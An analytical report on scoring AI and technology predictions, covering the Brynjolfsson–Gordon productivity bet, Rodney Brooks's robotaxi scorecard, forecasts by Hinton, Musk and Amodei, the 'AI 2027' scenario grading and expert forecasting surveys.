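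Firms' reasons for adopting AI do not reliably predict its effects either. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI in 2016–18 with later figures for their industries. TechInformed reports that productivity later grew relatively faster in industries where firms wanted to expand their range of products. In industries where firms wanted to automate work, labour's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

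### The bet between Gordon and Brynjolfsson

The American economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a bet on productivity growth that official figures can settle. Brynjolfsson expects AI to bring a productivity boom, while Gordon doubts that recent inventions can match those of the past. The terms, registered on the website Long Bets, don't mention AI. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in the private nonfarm business sector averages more than 1.8 per cent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Otherwise Gordon wins.

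The line is above labour productivity growth in the 2010s, which was about 1.5 per cent a year according to the Economic Innovation Group (2026), but below what Gordon himself once expected. *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (Gordon, 2010) forecast growth of 2.05 per cent a year in the same sector for 2007–2027, and 1.7 per cent for the whole economy. Growth in the 2010s was lower than both forecasts, so Gordon, the best-known pessimist about productivity, had been too optimistic.

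Recent productivity figures have favoured Brynjolfsson. Marketplace (2025) reported in March that the Labor Department's figure for productivity growth in 2024 was 2.7 per cent. For 2025, Barron's' *Erik Brynjolfsson* gives his own unofficial estimate, also 2.7 per cent. He has not claimed victory, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post by a friend and co-author. The co-author concedes under the title that he should have written "probably here". On Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, 14 forecasters put Brynjolfsson's chance of being right at 66 per cent.

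The result may depend on fine details. If growth averaged 2 per cent a year from the start of the bet to early 2026, Brynjolfsson would need about 1.5 per cent a year for the rest of the decade to win. The American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* contrasts two official projections, 2.9 per cent a year from the administration and 1.4 per cent from the Congressional Budget Office. The first would easily win him the bet, and the second seems to fall just short. But the budget office's figure covers the whole economy, including government, where measured productivity grows slowly. In Gordon's 2010 forecast, productivity grew 0.35 points faster in the business sector than in the whole economy. Adding that to 1.4 gives 1.75 per cent, which would be enough for Brynjolfsson to win.

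Even a wide margin wouldn't show that AI was responsible. The bet began almost three years before ChatGPT, and its opening months included the pandemic. When restaurants and shops closed, average output per hour rose because the people still working were in better-paid industries. If 80 hours of work produce $100 each and 20 hours produce $30 each, the average is $86. Removing half of the low-output hours raises it to about $92, although nobody has become more productive. The effect reverses when those workers return, but other changes since 2020, such as remote work and a surge of new businesses, could have lasting effects on the average.

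The adoption figures also make it hard to credit AI with the strong productivity growth of 2024, when only about one firm in twenty used it in production. Large firms used it more, so AI users may have accounted for a tenth of output. In that case, AI would have had to make those firms 10 per cent more productive that year to add one point to national productivity growth. Some firms may have gained that much, but most executives reported no effect.

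A win for Gordon would be equally hard to interpret. AI might have added half a percentage point a year to growth while an ageing workforce or trade barriers slowed the economy. Economists faced the same question about computers. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026) estimates that a consensus took about 13 years to form. A similar wait after ChatGPT's release would last until about 2035, five years after the bet is due.

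## Dated predictions by named individuals

Gordon and Brynjolfsson each made one numerical prediction, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made many more. On 1 January 2018, Brooks (2018) published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, complaining that pundits made wild forecasts and took no responsibility for them. He promised to score the list every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95, and has now done so eight times. Few people, if any, have left as full a public record of their predictions.

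### How Brooks's list works

Brooks used three labels. "NET 2028" (no earlier than) means the event will not happen before 2028, "BY 2028" means it will have happened by then, and "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means not before 2050. Some entries combine two labels to make a window. For example, he expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. He gave no probabilities, so a reader has to treat every entry as close to certain.

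The three tables have 43 entries, some with more than one date, for a total of 53 dates. Of these, 42 are for predictions that something will not happen before a certain year, and 11 are for predictions that something will happen by or in a certain year.

Each January Brooks copies the tables, adds comments and colours the dates he can now judge. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) uses green for accurate, red for too pessimistic and blue for too optimistic. Brooks (2025) added a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that seem to be what he had said would take much longer, but that he thinks depend on human help the companies don't advertise.

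He says he has never changed the original wording or dates, but one date did change. His forecast for the first driverless taxi service in a major US city was "NET 2022" (no earlier than 2022) in 2018 and in the 2021 scorecard, but "NET 2021" in the scorecards for 2025 and 2026. The change looks like a copying error and makes the forecast slightly easier to meet, though his verdict is the same either way.

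In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) retired the long tables in late July 2026 and settled seven dates early, all between 2026 and 2028. He counted six "no earlier than" dates as correct. The seventh was a forecast that tourists would be making weekly trips to the edge of space by 2026. It can't come true because Blue Origin, the company most likely to do it, paused those flights for two years. Brooks concedes that he was too optimistic, although he introduces the space section by calling both its early verdicts correct. Nineteen dates remain, five of them "not in my lifetime".

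Some of his early verdicts were safe. He had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5 per cent. His verdict on driverless taxis was riskier.

### The driverless taxi forecasts

Three of the 2018 forecasts depend heavily on what "driverless" means.

| Forecast of 2018 | Date | Brooks's verdict | Verdict if remote human help is allowed |
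|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Correct | Correct, unless Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, counts as a major city |
| A service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area | NET 2032 | Hemming and hawing | Wrong by about eight years |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Correct, called early | Open |

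The original post said that the milestones were about sustainable businesses, not demonstrations, but it didn't mention remote help. A year later, Brooks added that a driverless service must have no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". He wrote this before any company ran a taxi service without a driver on board, so he did not add the condition to excuse a failed forecast.

He then widened it. When Waymo, Google's sister company, opened its service in Chandler to the public in 2020, the cars had nobody at the wheel, but Waymo said they still had "remote overseers", so Brooks refused to count it. Waymo's remote staff don't drive the cars, though; they respond to a car's requests for guidance or tell it to go round an obstacle. A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much the cars relied on them. Brooks (2026) recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January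 01* that cars at dark traffic lights sent staff requests to confirm that they could go, the requests piled up, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions.

Brooks has a good reason to care about remote staff, because paying them uses up part of the saving from not paying a driver, which was the main economic promise of driverless taxis. But someone who read in 2018 that such a service would not exist before 2032 would have been surprised to hail an empty car in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks conceded that the service "looks and feels like" what he had forecast, eight years early. His better objection is that the service does not meet the "arbitrary" condition, since Waymo picks the stopping place and rarely drops him at his door, but on the most natural reading the forecast was still wrong.

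For the 50-city forecast, he relaxed the rule to count services with remote operators, but not cars with a safety driver in the front. This made the forecast harder for him to get right, and he deserves credit for it. But he didn't apply the relaxed rule to the 2032 forecast, which would have been a miss under it.

Brooks also argued in July that Waymo would double its cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold to 50 in 2027. Waymo was in 14 cities by 2 September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Reaching 50 before 2028 would now require growth of about 3.6 times in 16 months. Brooks will probably be right, but he could have given the forecast a probability, such as 95 per cent, and waited for the result.

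Even the count of cities depends on whether it includes those where access is still limited. In Denver, San Diego and Tampa, Waymo started by gradually admitting people who had signed up. On 14 October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car. Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites state regulator figures showing that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September and drove nearly half of its miles there without a passenger. The service is therefore far past the demonstration stage, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether it has met Brooks's 2018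 condition of a sustainable business.

### Why "no earlier than" is easy to get right

Brooks's own verdicts, counted by type of forecast, differ sharply.

| Type of forecast | Dates settled | Correct | Wrong | Hemming and hawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will not happen before a date | 25 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Will happen by, or in, a year | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event comes early, so any delay helps the forecaster, whether it comes from technical trouble, a cautious regulator, a lack of money or a pandemic. The format also doesn't penalise excessive caution. Brooks said 2027 for electric cars, but a forecast of 2060 would also have been correct so far. Brooks calls his own date "wildly optimistic", but it still counts as a hit. In 2021 he considered marking such dates in pale blue if the event still hadn't happened years later, which would have partly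 fixed the problem.

The outcomes also depend on each other. If self-driving cars spread slowly, most of the forecasts in that table come true together. Brooks (2026) explains the general view behind them in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He argues that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that people go wrong by confusing that time scale with others. His 23 hits are good evidence for this view, but not 23 separate tests of his skill.

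Brooks's own predictions look better against what other people expected at the time. He keeps a slide of about 20 predictions by car and technology executives about self-driving cars, copied from a website in March 2017. Eighteen fell due by the end of 2025, and by his account none has come true. Always predicting "no change" would also have beaten the executives, but hardly anyone in the industry was recommending that. Hiltzik (2024), in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, presents Brooks's scorecard as a corrective to technology promoters' promises, and it works better as a corrective than as proof of foresight.

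Brooks dated some events too late and others too early. He said that venture capitalists would not see through the fashion for deep learning before 2021, but later decided that many had done so sooner. He admitted that he had written that forecast out of frustration. He expected two companies to have launched people into orbit from the US by 2022, but the second, Boeing, did so only in June 2024. He also forecast that conversational agents with long-term context would be in use in 2025. He marks this as too optimistic because language models lack a proper memory of past events. That may be too harsh, since by then ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations.

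One of Rodney Brooks's best predictions was that a "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already published in 2018. Large language models fit that description well. Yet in January 2021 he wrote that he saw no real candidates, and in the same post he dismissed GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, as a "mirage" that would never be part of a serious product. His scorecard doesn't count this bad misjudgement, because the remark had no date and wasn't in his tables.

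### Four famous claims, part by part

Brooks worded his predictions with scoring in mind. Most well-known claims come from talks and interviews and are vague, so a scorer has to split them into parts.

| Speaker and date | Part of the claim | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, autumn 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists within five years | Autumn 2021 | False, except on some narrow tests |
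| | "It might be ten years" | Autumn 2026 | Depends on the task |
| | There are already plenty of radiologists | None | False in the US |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | False; there were none |
| | Cheaper than Uber and Lyft | End of 2020 | False; there was no service |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 per cent of code in three to six months | September 2025 | False for all code; true at Anthropic, according to Amodei |
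| | AI may write essentially all code in 12 months | March 2026 | Can't be scored, because of "may" |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | May 2030 | Open |
| | Unemployment could reach 10–20 per cent | May 2030 | Open |

#### Hinton on radiologists

Hinton made the prediction at a conference in Toronto. Most people who quote it, including Brooks, stop at "within five years", but he went on to say that it might be ten, and that "we've got plenty of radiologists already". The ten-year deadline passed only this autumn.

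By the five-year deadline, the evidence was mostly against him. In September 2021, a systematic review by Freeman and colleagues in the *BMJ* examined AI for breast cancer screening, one of the most studied uses. It found that 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together. However, Google researchers had reported in *Nature* in 2020 that their system beat six radiologists in a test on mammograms, so the claim could count as true if "better" means "better in one study".

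The ten-year version of the prediction was more accurate. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women randomly assigned each mammogram either to the usual two radiologists or to a process in which AI rated the risk first. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them. According to results published in 2025, the AI-supported process found 29 per cent more cancers with about the same rate of false alarms, and it cut the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. The trial shows that AI can take over a large part of one reading task, but not that AI alone does better than radiologists, because radiologists read the images in both groups.

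Hospitals did not need fewer radiologists as a result. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. She also cited a study in which radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. If AI cut all of that work by 44 per cent, the reduction in the Swedish trial, it would free about 16 per cent of their time (0.36 × 44), which a modest rise in the number of scans would use up.

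Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. A scorer should ignore the image-analysis qualification, because listeners in 2016 could not have known about it. Medical schools that had followed his advice would have cut the supply of radiologists just as hospitals ran short of them.

#### Musk on robotaxis

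At an event for investors on 22 April 2019 (Brooks gives the date as the 23rd), Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised "one million robo-taxis" in 2020, at prices "significantly cheaper for riders than what Uber and Lyft cost today". He reasoned that Tesla had already sold, or soon would have sold, enough cars with the necessary hardware, and that a software update would turn them all into taxis at once.

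Musk's prediction is the easiest of the four to score, because it has a number, a year and a visible outcome. Brooks counted zero driverless taxis at the end of 2020. Musk had said "next year for sure", and if we read that as a 95 per cent probability, the Brier score is 0.90, close to the worst possible. Cars that merely had the hardware should not count, because they couldn't carry paying passengers without a driver.

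By Brooks's count, Musk's statement in late 2024 that Tesla would have fully autonomous driving the following year was his eleventh such promise in a row. When Tesla started a service in Austin in 2025, it had about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk said that the Austin fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, and in November he said that it would double, to about 60. Sixty cars would be 0.006 per cent of the number he had promised for 2020.

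#### Amodei on code and jobs

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He said that in 12 months AI might be writing "essentially all" of it, but he didn't say whose code he meant.

Amodei spoke of a "world" where this would be true, and on that reading he was wrong. In October 2025, a month after the deadline, Google's parent company told investors that AI generated nearly half of its code, and Google was not slow to adopt AI. The same month, Amodei said the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. But Anthropic sells the tool that writes the code, and he named his own company as the test only after the deadline. The share of code written by AI has kept rising since, so the worldwide claim was wrong more about the date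 than the direction.

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code was about adoption, though many people heard it as a forecast about jobs. Even a correct figure would not show what happened to programmers. AI's share would reach 90 per cent without anyone losing work if engineers wrote as many lines as before and AI added nine times as many. Amodei himself said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the design decisions.

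On 28 May 2025, Axios reported Dario Amodei as saying in an interview that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent in the next one to five years. The wording is the journalists' summary, and because it says "could", no outcome can prove it wrong. If a scorer reads it as a forecast, the deadline is 28 May 2030, and counting it as a miss before then would be a mistake.

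The two parts of the prediction need separate scores. No official statistic counts "entry-level white-collar jobs", so a scorer would have to define the group now, for instance as workers aged 22 to 25 in a fixed list of office occupations. The 13 per cent relative fall in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, described earlier, is well short of half, and its cause is disputed.

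The official US unemployment rate, published monthly, was 4.2 per cent in May 2025. Raising it to 10 per cent would take about ten million more unemployed people in a labour force of 170 million. If they all came from the lost half of entry-level office jobs, there would have to be about 20 million such jobs to begin with, and nobody who lost one could find other work. US unemployment has reached 10 per cent in three periods since 1948 (1982–83, 2009 and 2020). Three in 77 years is a chance of about 4 per cent a year, or 18 per cent over five years. A forecaster who thinks AI adds to the risk should start from 18 per cent and go higher. Since recessions or a pandemic caused all three, a rate of 10 per cent in 2029 would not by itself show that Amodei was right about AI.

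### Grading "AI 2027" by its pace

Some forecasters describe a whole sequence of events instead of making one claim. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems automate programming and then improve themselves to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), two of the scenario's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, asked how fast events in 2025 had moved compared with the scenario, instead of whether each statement was true.

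Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction a multiplier, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April and took six months to reach $500 billion, in October. Dividing the two predicted months by the six actual months gives a pace of about a third. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the multipliers within categories and then across them, and got between 58 and 66 per cent, which they summarise as roughly 65.

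Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given them a more favourable result, with a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. They rejected that method because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they consider less central.

The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the $18 billion predicted. The scenario also predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent.

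The length of programming task that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability was the most awkward forecast to grade. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group published, which contained an error. Readers saw the curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast.

The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research raises a similar question. The group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, partly because a controlled trial found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. In a reply under the post, the AI Futures Project (2026) argues that there was significant progress over the year, measured from the lower starting point, and that the grade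 is "arguably" too harsh.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in practice, but that many companies would still use them. They admitted that one passage, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it. They judged the prediction that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals to be wrong, because they estimated the gap at two months or less.

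Forecasters can use a grade based on pace to revise their predicted dates. If progress continues at 65 per cent of the predicted speed, the scenario's rise to superintelligence moves from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In February the group pushed this range back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

The drawback of scoring by pace is that a prediction that misses its date still earns partial credit, so a figure that moves at a third of the predicted speed adds a third of a point to the average. The method also assumes that slow progress in the first nine months is informative about the later steps, which are of a different kind. The scenario's boldest claims, that AI would take over research and then surpass people at everything, had not yet come due. The writers scored their own predictions, but they published each one and its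 outcome in a spreadsheet, so others can check them.

### Why lists of failed predictions give no hit rate

Hinton and Musk appear in many collections of bad technology predictions. Such a list can show that confident experts are sometimes badly wrong, but not how often, because it leaves out the total number of predictions. Twenty failures would mean a hit rate of 20 per cent if there were 25 predictions, and 98 per cent if there were 1,000.

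Well-known predictions are an even more biased sample, because journalists repeat bold predictions and repeat them again if they fail spectacularly. Lists of successful predictions are biased too. At an event in London in 2013, someone asked Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, when robotaxis would arrive there, and he jokingly answered 22 June 2026. In *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026), he calls this almost exactly right, since three companies were waiting for regulators' permission to start. He says he based the date on his real expectations, but plenty of speakers have answered such questions, and nobody has collected the dates that were far off.

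The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. That is a hit rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if the partly right predictions count as half. The report's publishers also have a page that highlights predictions they got right. Readers who saw only those predictions, or only the 23 misses, would badly misjudge the publishers' accuracy.

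Brooks's slide of executives' predictions is better than most lists of failures because he copied an existing list in 2017, before anyone knew the outcomes, so the failures can be counted against a known total. None of the 18 predictions that fell due came true. If they were independent, the true success rate for such predictions could still be as high as 15 per cent. But they were far from independent, because they all needed the same technology to work. Brooks also judged them by his own strict idea of "driverless".

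Keeping a record of each person's predictions helps, but someone still has to choose which ones to include. The AI Prophecy Index, a website that tracks public AI forecasts, lists 22 for Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the eight predictions its writer considers major in his 2024 essay. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. His success rate is 75 per cent if only the four with a verdict count and 38 per cent if all eight do. The writer stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which few graders do.

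A fair sample would start from a source chosen without regard to how its predictions turned out, such as every interview and investor call that a fixed group of executives and researchers gave in 2019. Coders would extract every dated statement about AI, including the dull ones, and report how many were too vague to score. They would include only predictions due by a certain date and wait until that date to score them, because otherwise predictions that came true early would be counted before others had time to fail. People who weren't told who made each prediction would judge the outcomes, and a baseline fixed beforehand would show how many of the correct predictions were easy.

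A sample of dated predictions would need about 100 independent claims to estimate a hit rate to within ten percentage points. Musk's eleven annual promises of self-driving cars are closer to one forecast than to eleven, so 100 claims from five executives who often repeat themselves might be little more informative than a handful of independent claims.

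## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments that collected probabilities

Surveys and tournaments avoid most of the problems of collecting public predictions one speaker at a time. The organisers fix the questions in advance, everyone in a group answers the same ones, and nobody can quietly drop a failed forecast. If respondents give probabilities, a scorer can apply the Brier or logarithmic score without having to interpret their wording. However, few surveys and tournaments about AI have reached their deadlines, and most of the questions that have resolved concern what AI can do rather than how it changes jobs or daily life.

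### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed machine-learning researchers about 32 specific tasks, including folding laundry, transcribing speech and writing a top-forty song. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would be until there was a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that AI could do it. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could manage it in under a year if it chose to. Each participant received a random subset of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

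Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, graded the survey's forecasts six and a half years later. He allowed a year for a laboratory to act on what had become feasible, so he used the probabilities experts had given for five and a half years after the survey. He rounded down to the nearest stated probability, so if the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance by year three and a 50 per cent chance by year ten, he counted the forecast as 10 per cent.

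| Experts' median probability | Milestones | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 per cent | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49 per cent | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89 per cent | 7 | 3 |
| About 90 per cent | 1 | 1 |

Levermore estimated that the forecasts implied about nine successes and judged that ten had happened. The rounding made the experts look slightly less accurate than they were. His rough estimates for the 20 milestones in the second row average about 20 per cent. Using that figure instead of 10 per cent would improve the Brier score by about 0.02.

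Copies of Levermore's post give two different Brier scores, 0.19 and 0.21. On 3 March 2023, two days after publication, he changed two verdicts in response to a reader's comment. He changed his verdict on whether AI could beat the best human players of the computer game StarCraft from true to false. This didn't affect the score, because the experts had given it 50 per cent, which scores 0.25 either way. He also changed his verdict on whether AI could concisely explain its play in any game from false to true, because ChatGPT had explained its Scrabble moves well and had clearly described what it imagined another program was doing in a different game. The experts had given that milestone 10 per cent, so its penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.81, enough to move the average over 32 milestones from 0.1875 to 0.2125. The copy on AI Impacts' blog still has the old score.

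One debatable verdict on whether a milestone was met can move the result as much as a real difference in skill. Levermore's 90 per cent range for the number of milestones met was 7 to 15. If the experts had given every doubtful milestone a 10 per cent probability, the Brier score could range from about 0.14 to 0.34.

A score of 0.21 beats the 0.25 from always saying 50 per cent, but saying 31 per cent for every milestone would also have scored 0.21. That baseline is too strict, because nobody could have known in 2016 that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, but it shows that a forecaster could get this score without telling the milestones apart. To test whether the experts could tell them apart, Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones. The shuffled set scored 0.31, worse than the average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles. The experts' 0.21 beats that average too,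 so they had some idea of which tasks would come first.

He also moved every forecast later or earlier to see whether the experts had predicted the milestones too early or too late. In the version that Rethink Priorities, his employer, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the score worsens to 0.26 if every milestone takes 1.5 times as long as the experts said, and to 0.29 if it comes 1.5 times sooner. Applying his rounding rule to the table he published gives scores of 0.24 and 0.25 instead. The original dates still score best, but the evidence is thin because only the eight milestones that experts had put at 50 per cent or more change their scores in the comparison with later dates.

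The experts' answers also depended on how Grace and Salvatier phrased the question. When asked how long it would take for AI to have an even chance of being able to write a top-forty hit, the median respondent said ten years, but when asked for the probability within ten years, the median answer was 27.5 per cent. A scorer who used the second answer would be grading a more cautious forecast of the same event.

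A good result from one panel may also be luck. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities copy, apparently the blogger Scott Alexander, said that AI Impacts' 2022 survey looked far worse. Its respondents put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months and at least one that AI had clearly already reached.

The dates by which experts saw an even chance had passed for 28 of the 32 milestones in the 2016 forecasts by the summer of 2026, so far more can now be tested than the eight available when Levermore did his scoring. The experts were most pessimistic about mathematics. They gave AI a 10 per cent chance of being able to prove and generate top theorems by 2026, and an even chance by 2066. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in November 2026. The milestone also requires AI to come up with theorems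 worth proving, so a scorer would still have to decide whether it does.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise from June to October 2022. According to its announcement of *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and specialists were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments about long-term dangers such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to each of four AI results.

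| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

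On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts' is 0.84. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1. Their log losses are 3.77 and 2.45, where a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.69. Log loss separates the two groups more clearly because the difference between their scores depends on the ratio of their probabilities, and the experts' probability was 3.7 times as high.

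The three benchmark figures differ because forecasters predicted a score, and the institute later calculated how much probability they had put on the actual one. If this means the probability of a score at least that high, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50 per cent over many questions, not 100. The experts' 43.5 per cent on QuALITY would then not be a miss, while the superforecasters' 7.2 per cent on MMLU would be a large one. The same language models produced all these results, so the four misses may largely be one mistake, an underestimate of how fast those models would improve.

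Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, though they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about their own fields.

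Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament.

Yet the typical superforecaster or expert did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or predicting that the trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, which these rules tend to get right. Questions about AI benchmarks don't fit that description well.

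The median forecast beat individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat a forecast that extended the trend. Combining forecasts helps because people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose two people give a 20 and a 60 per cent chance to an event that happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while their average forecast of 40 per cent scores 0.36. If both had said 40 per cent, combining their forecasts would have gained nothing. For the same reason, a median can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, such as doubting that AI would soon win Olympiad gold.

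### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The 2016 survey and the 2022 tournament each recorded opinions at a single point in time. The institute's monthly panel, LEAP, is meant to run for at least three years and to repeat earlier questions from its second year, so that researchers can see who changed their minds and who was right.

Murphy and colleagues listed four kinds of expert: computer scientists who work on AI, economists, people in the AI industry, and policy researchers. They looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited academics and key technical staff at leading companies. Of the roughly 4,000 people listed, about 7 per cent had completed a survey by the first report. The rate was 11 per cent for policy researchers but only 3.5 per cent for people in industry. They reweighted the answers to match the known characteristics of those they had set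 out to reach, and the main findings didn't change. Reweighting can't correct for things the lists don't record, such as how excited or worried a person is about AI.

The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Respondents see past data before they answer, and the institute bases some of their pay on accuracy, which it measures with proper scoring rules on questions that resolve soon enough. Murphy and colleagues still dropped a question about the use of AI in schools because many respondents had misunderstood it.

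The first three surveys, in 2025, included several questions about adoption and daily life.

| Question | Earlier figure | Median expert forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% in late 2024 (respondents saw 2%) | 18% |
| Private investment in AI worldwide, per year | $130 billion in 2024 | $260 billion |
| Adults who use AI for companionship or emotional support at least daily | 6% | 15% |
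| Share of US electricity used for AI | 1% | 7% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles | – | 20% |

The experts were far from certain about these figures. On work hours, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that the share would be below 9 per cent, half the central forecast of 18 per cent. Across all questions that allowed a range, about half of the total variation came from individual experts' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A summary such as "experts expect 18 per cent" leaves out both. The public expected less change, with a median forecast of 10 per cent of work hours.

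### Matching the forecasts to the right figures

Many numbers available before 2030 will look relevant to these forecasts but measure something else. The work-hours question is about the share of hours people work with AI's assistance. Like the similar question in the economists' survey, it depends on a future round of the St. Louis Fed's study, which also supplied the starting figure. The share of workers who use AI at all is much larger, the share of working time that AI saves is smaller, and neither can show whether the forecast is on course.

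Respondents forecasting the share of US work hours assisted by AI saw a baseline of 2 per cent, taken from an early draft of the study. A later draft gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 per cent, and Murphy and colleagues adopted its midpoint of 4.1 per cent. A page on a play-money forecasting site, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, reproduces the panel's intermediate forecasts of 4 per cent for 2025 and 8 per cent for 2027. The 2025 forecast is double the old baseline but almost the same as the new one.

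The 2030 forecast is similarly ambiguous. Eighteen per cent is nine times the figure respondents saw, but only about four times the revised one. A respondent who expected ninefold growth would have said 37 per cent after seeing the revised figure. The question asked for a level, so 18 per cent is the forecast to score, but an error could reflect the faulty baseline as well as poor judgement about AI. The very few traders on the play-money site put the middle of their distribution between 20 and 25 per cent.

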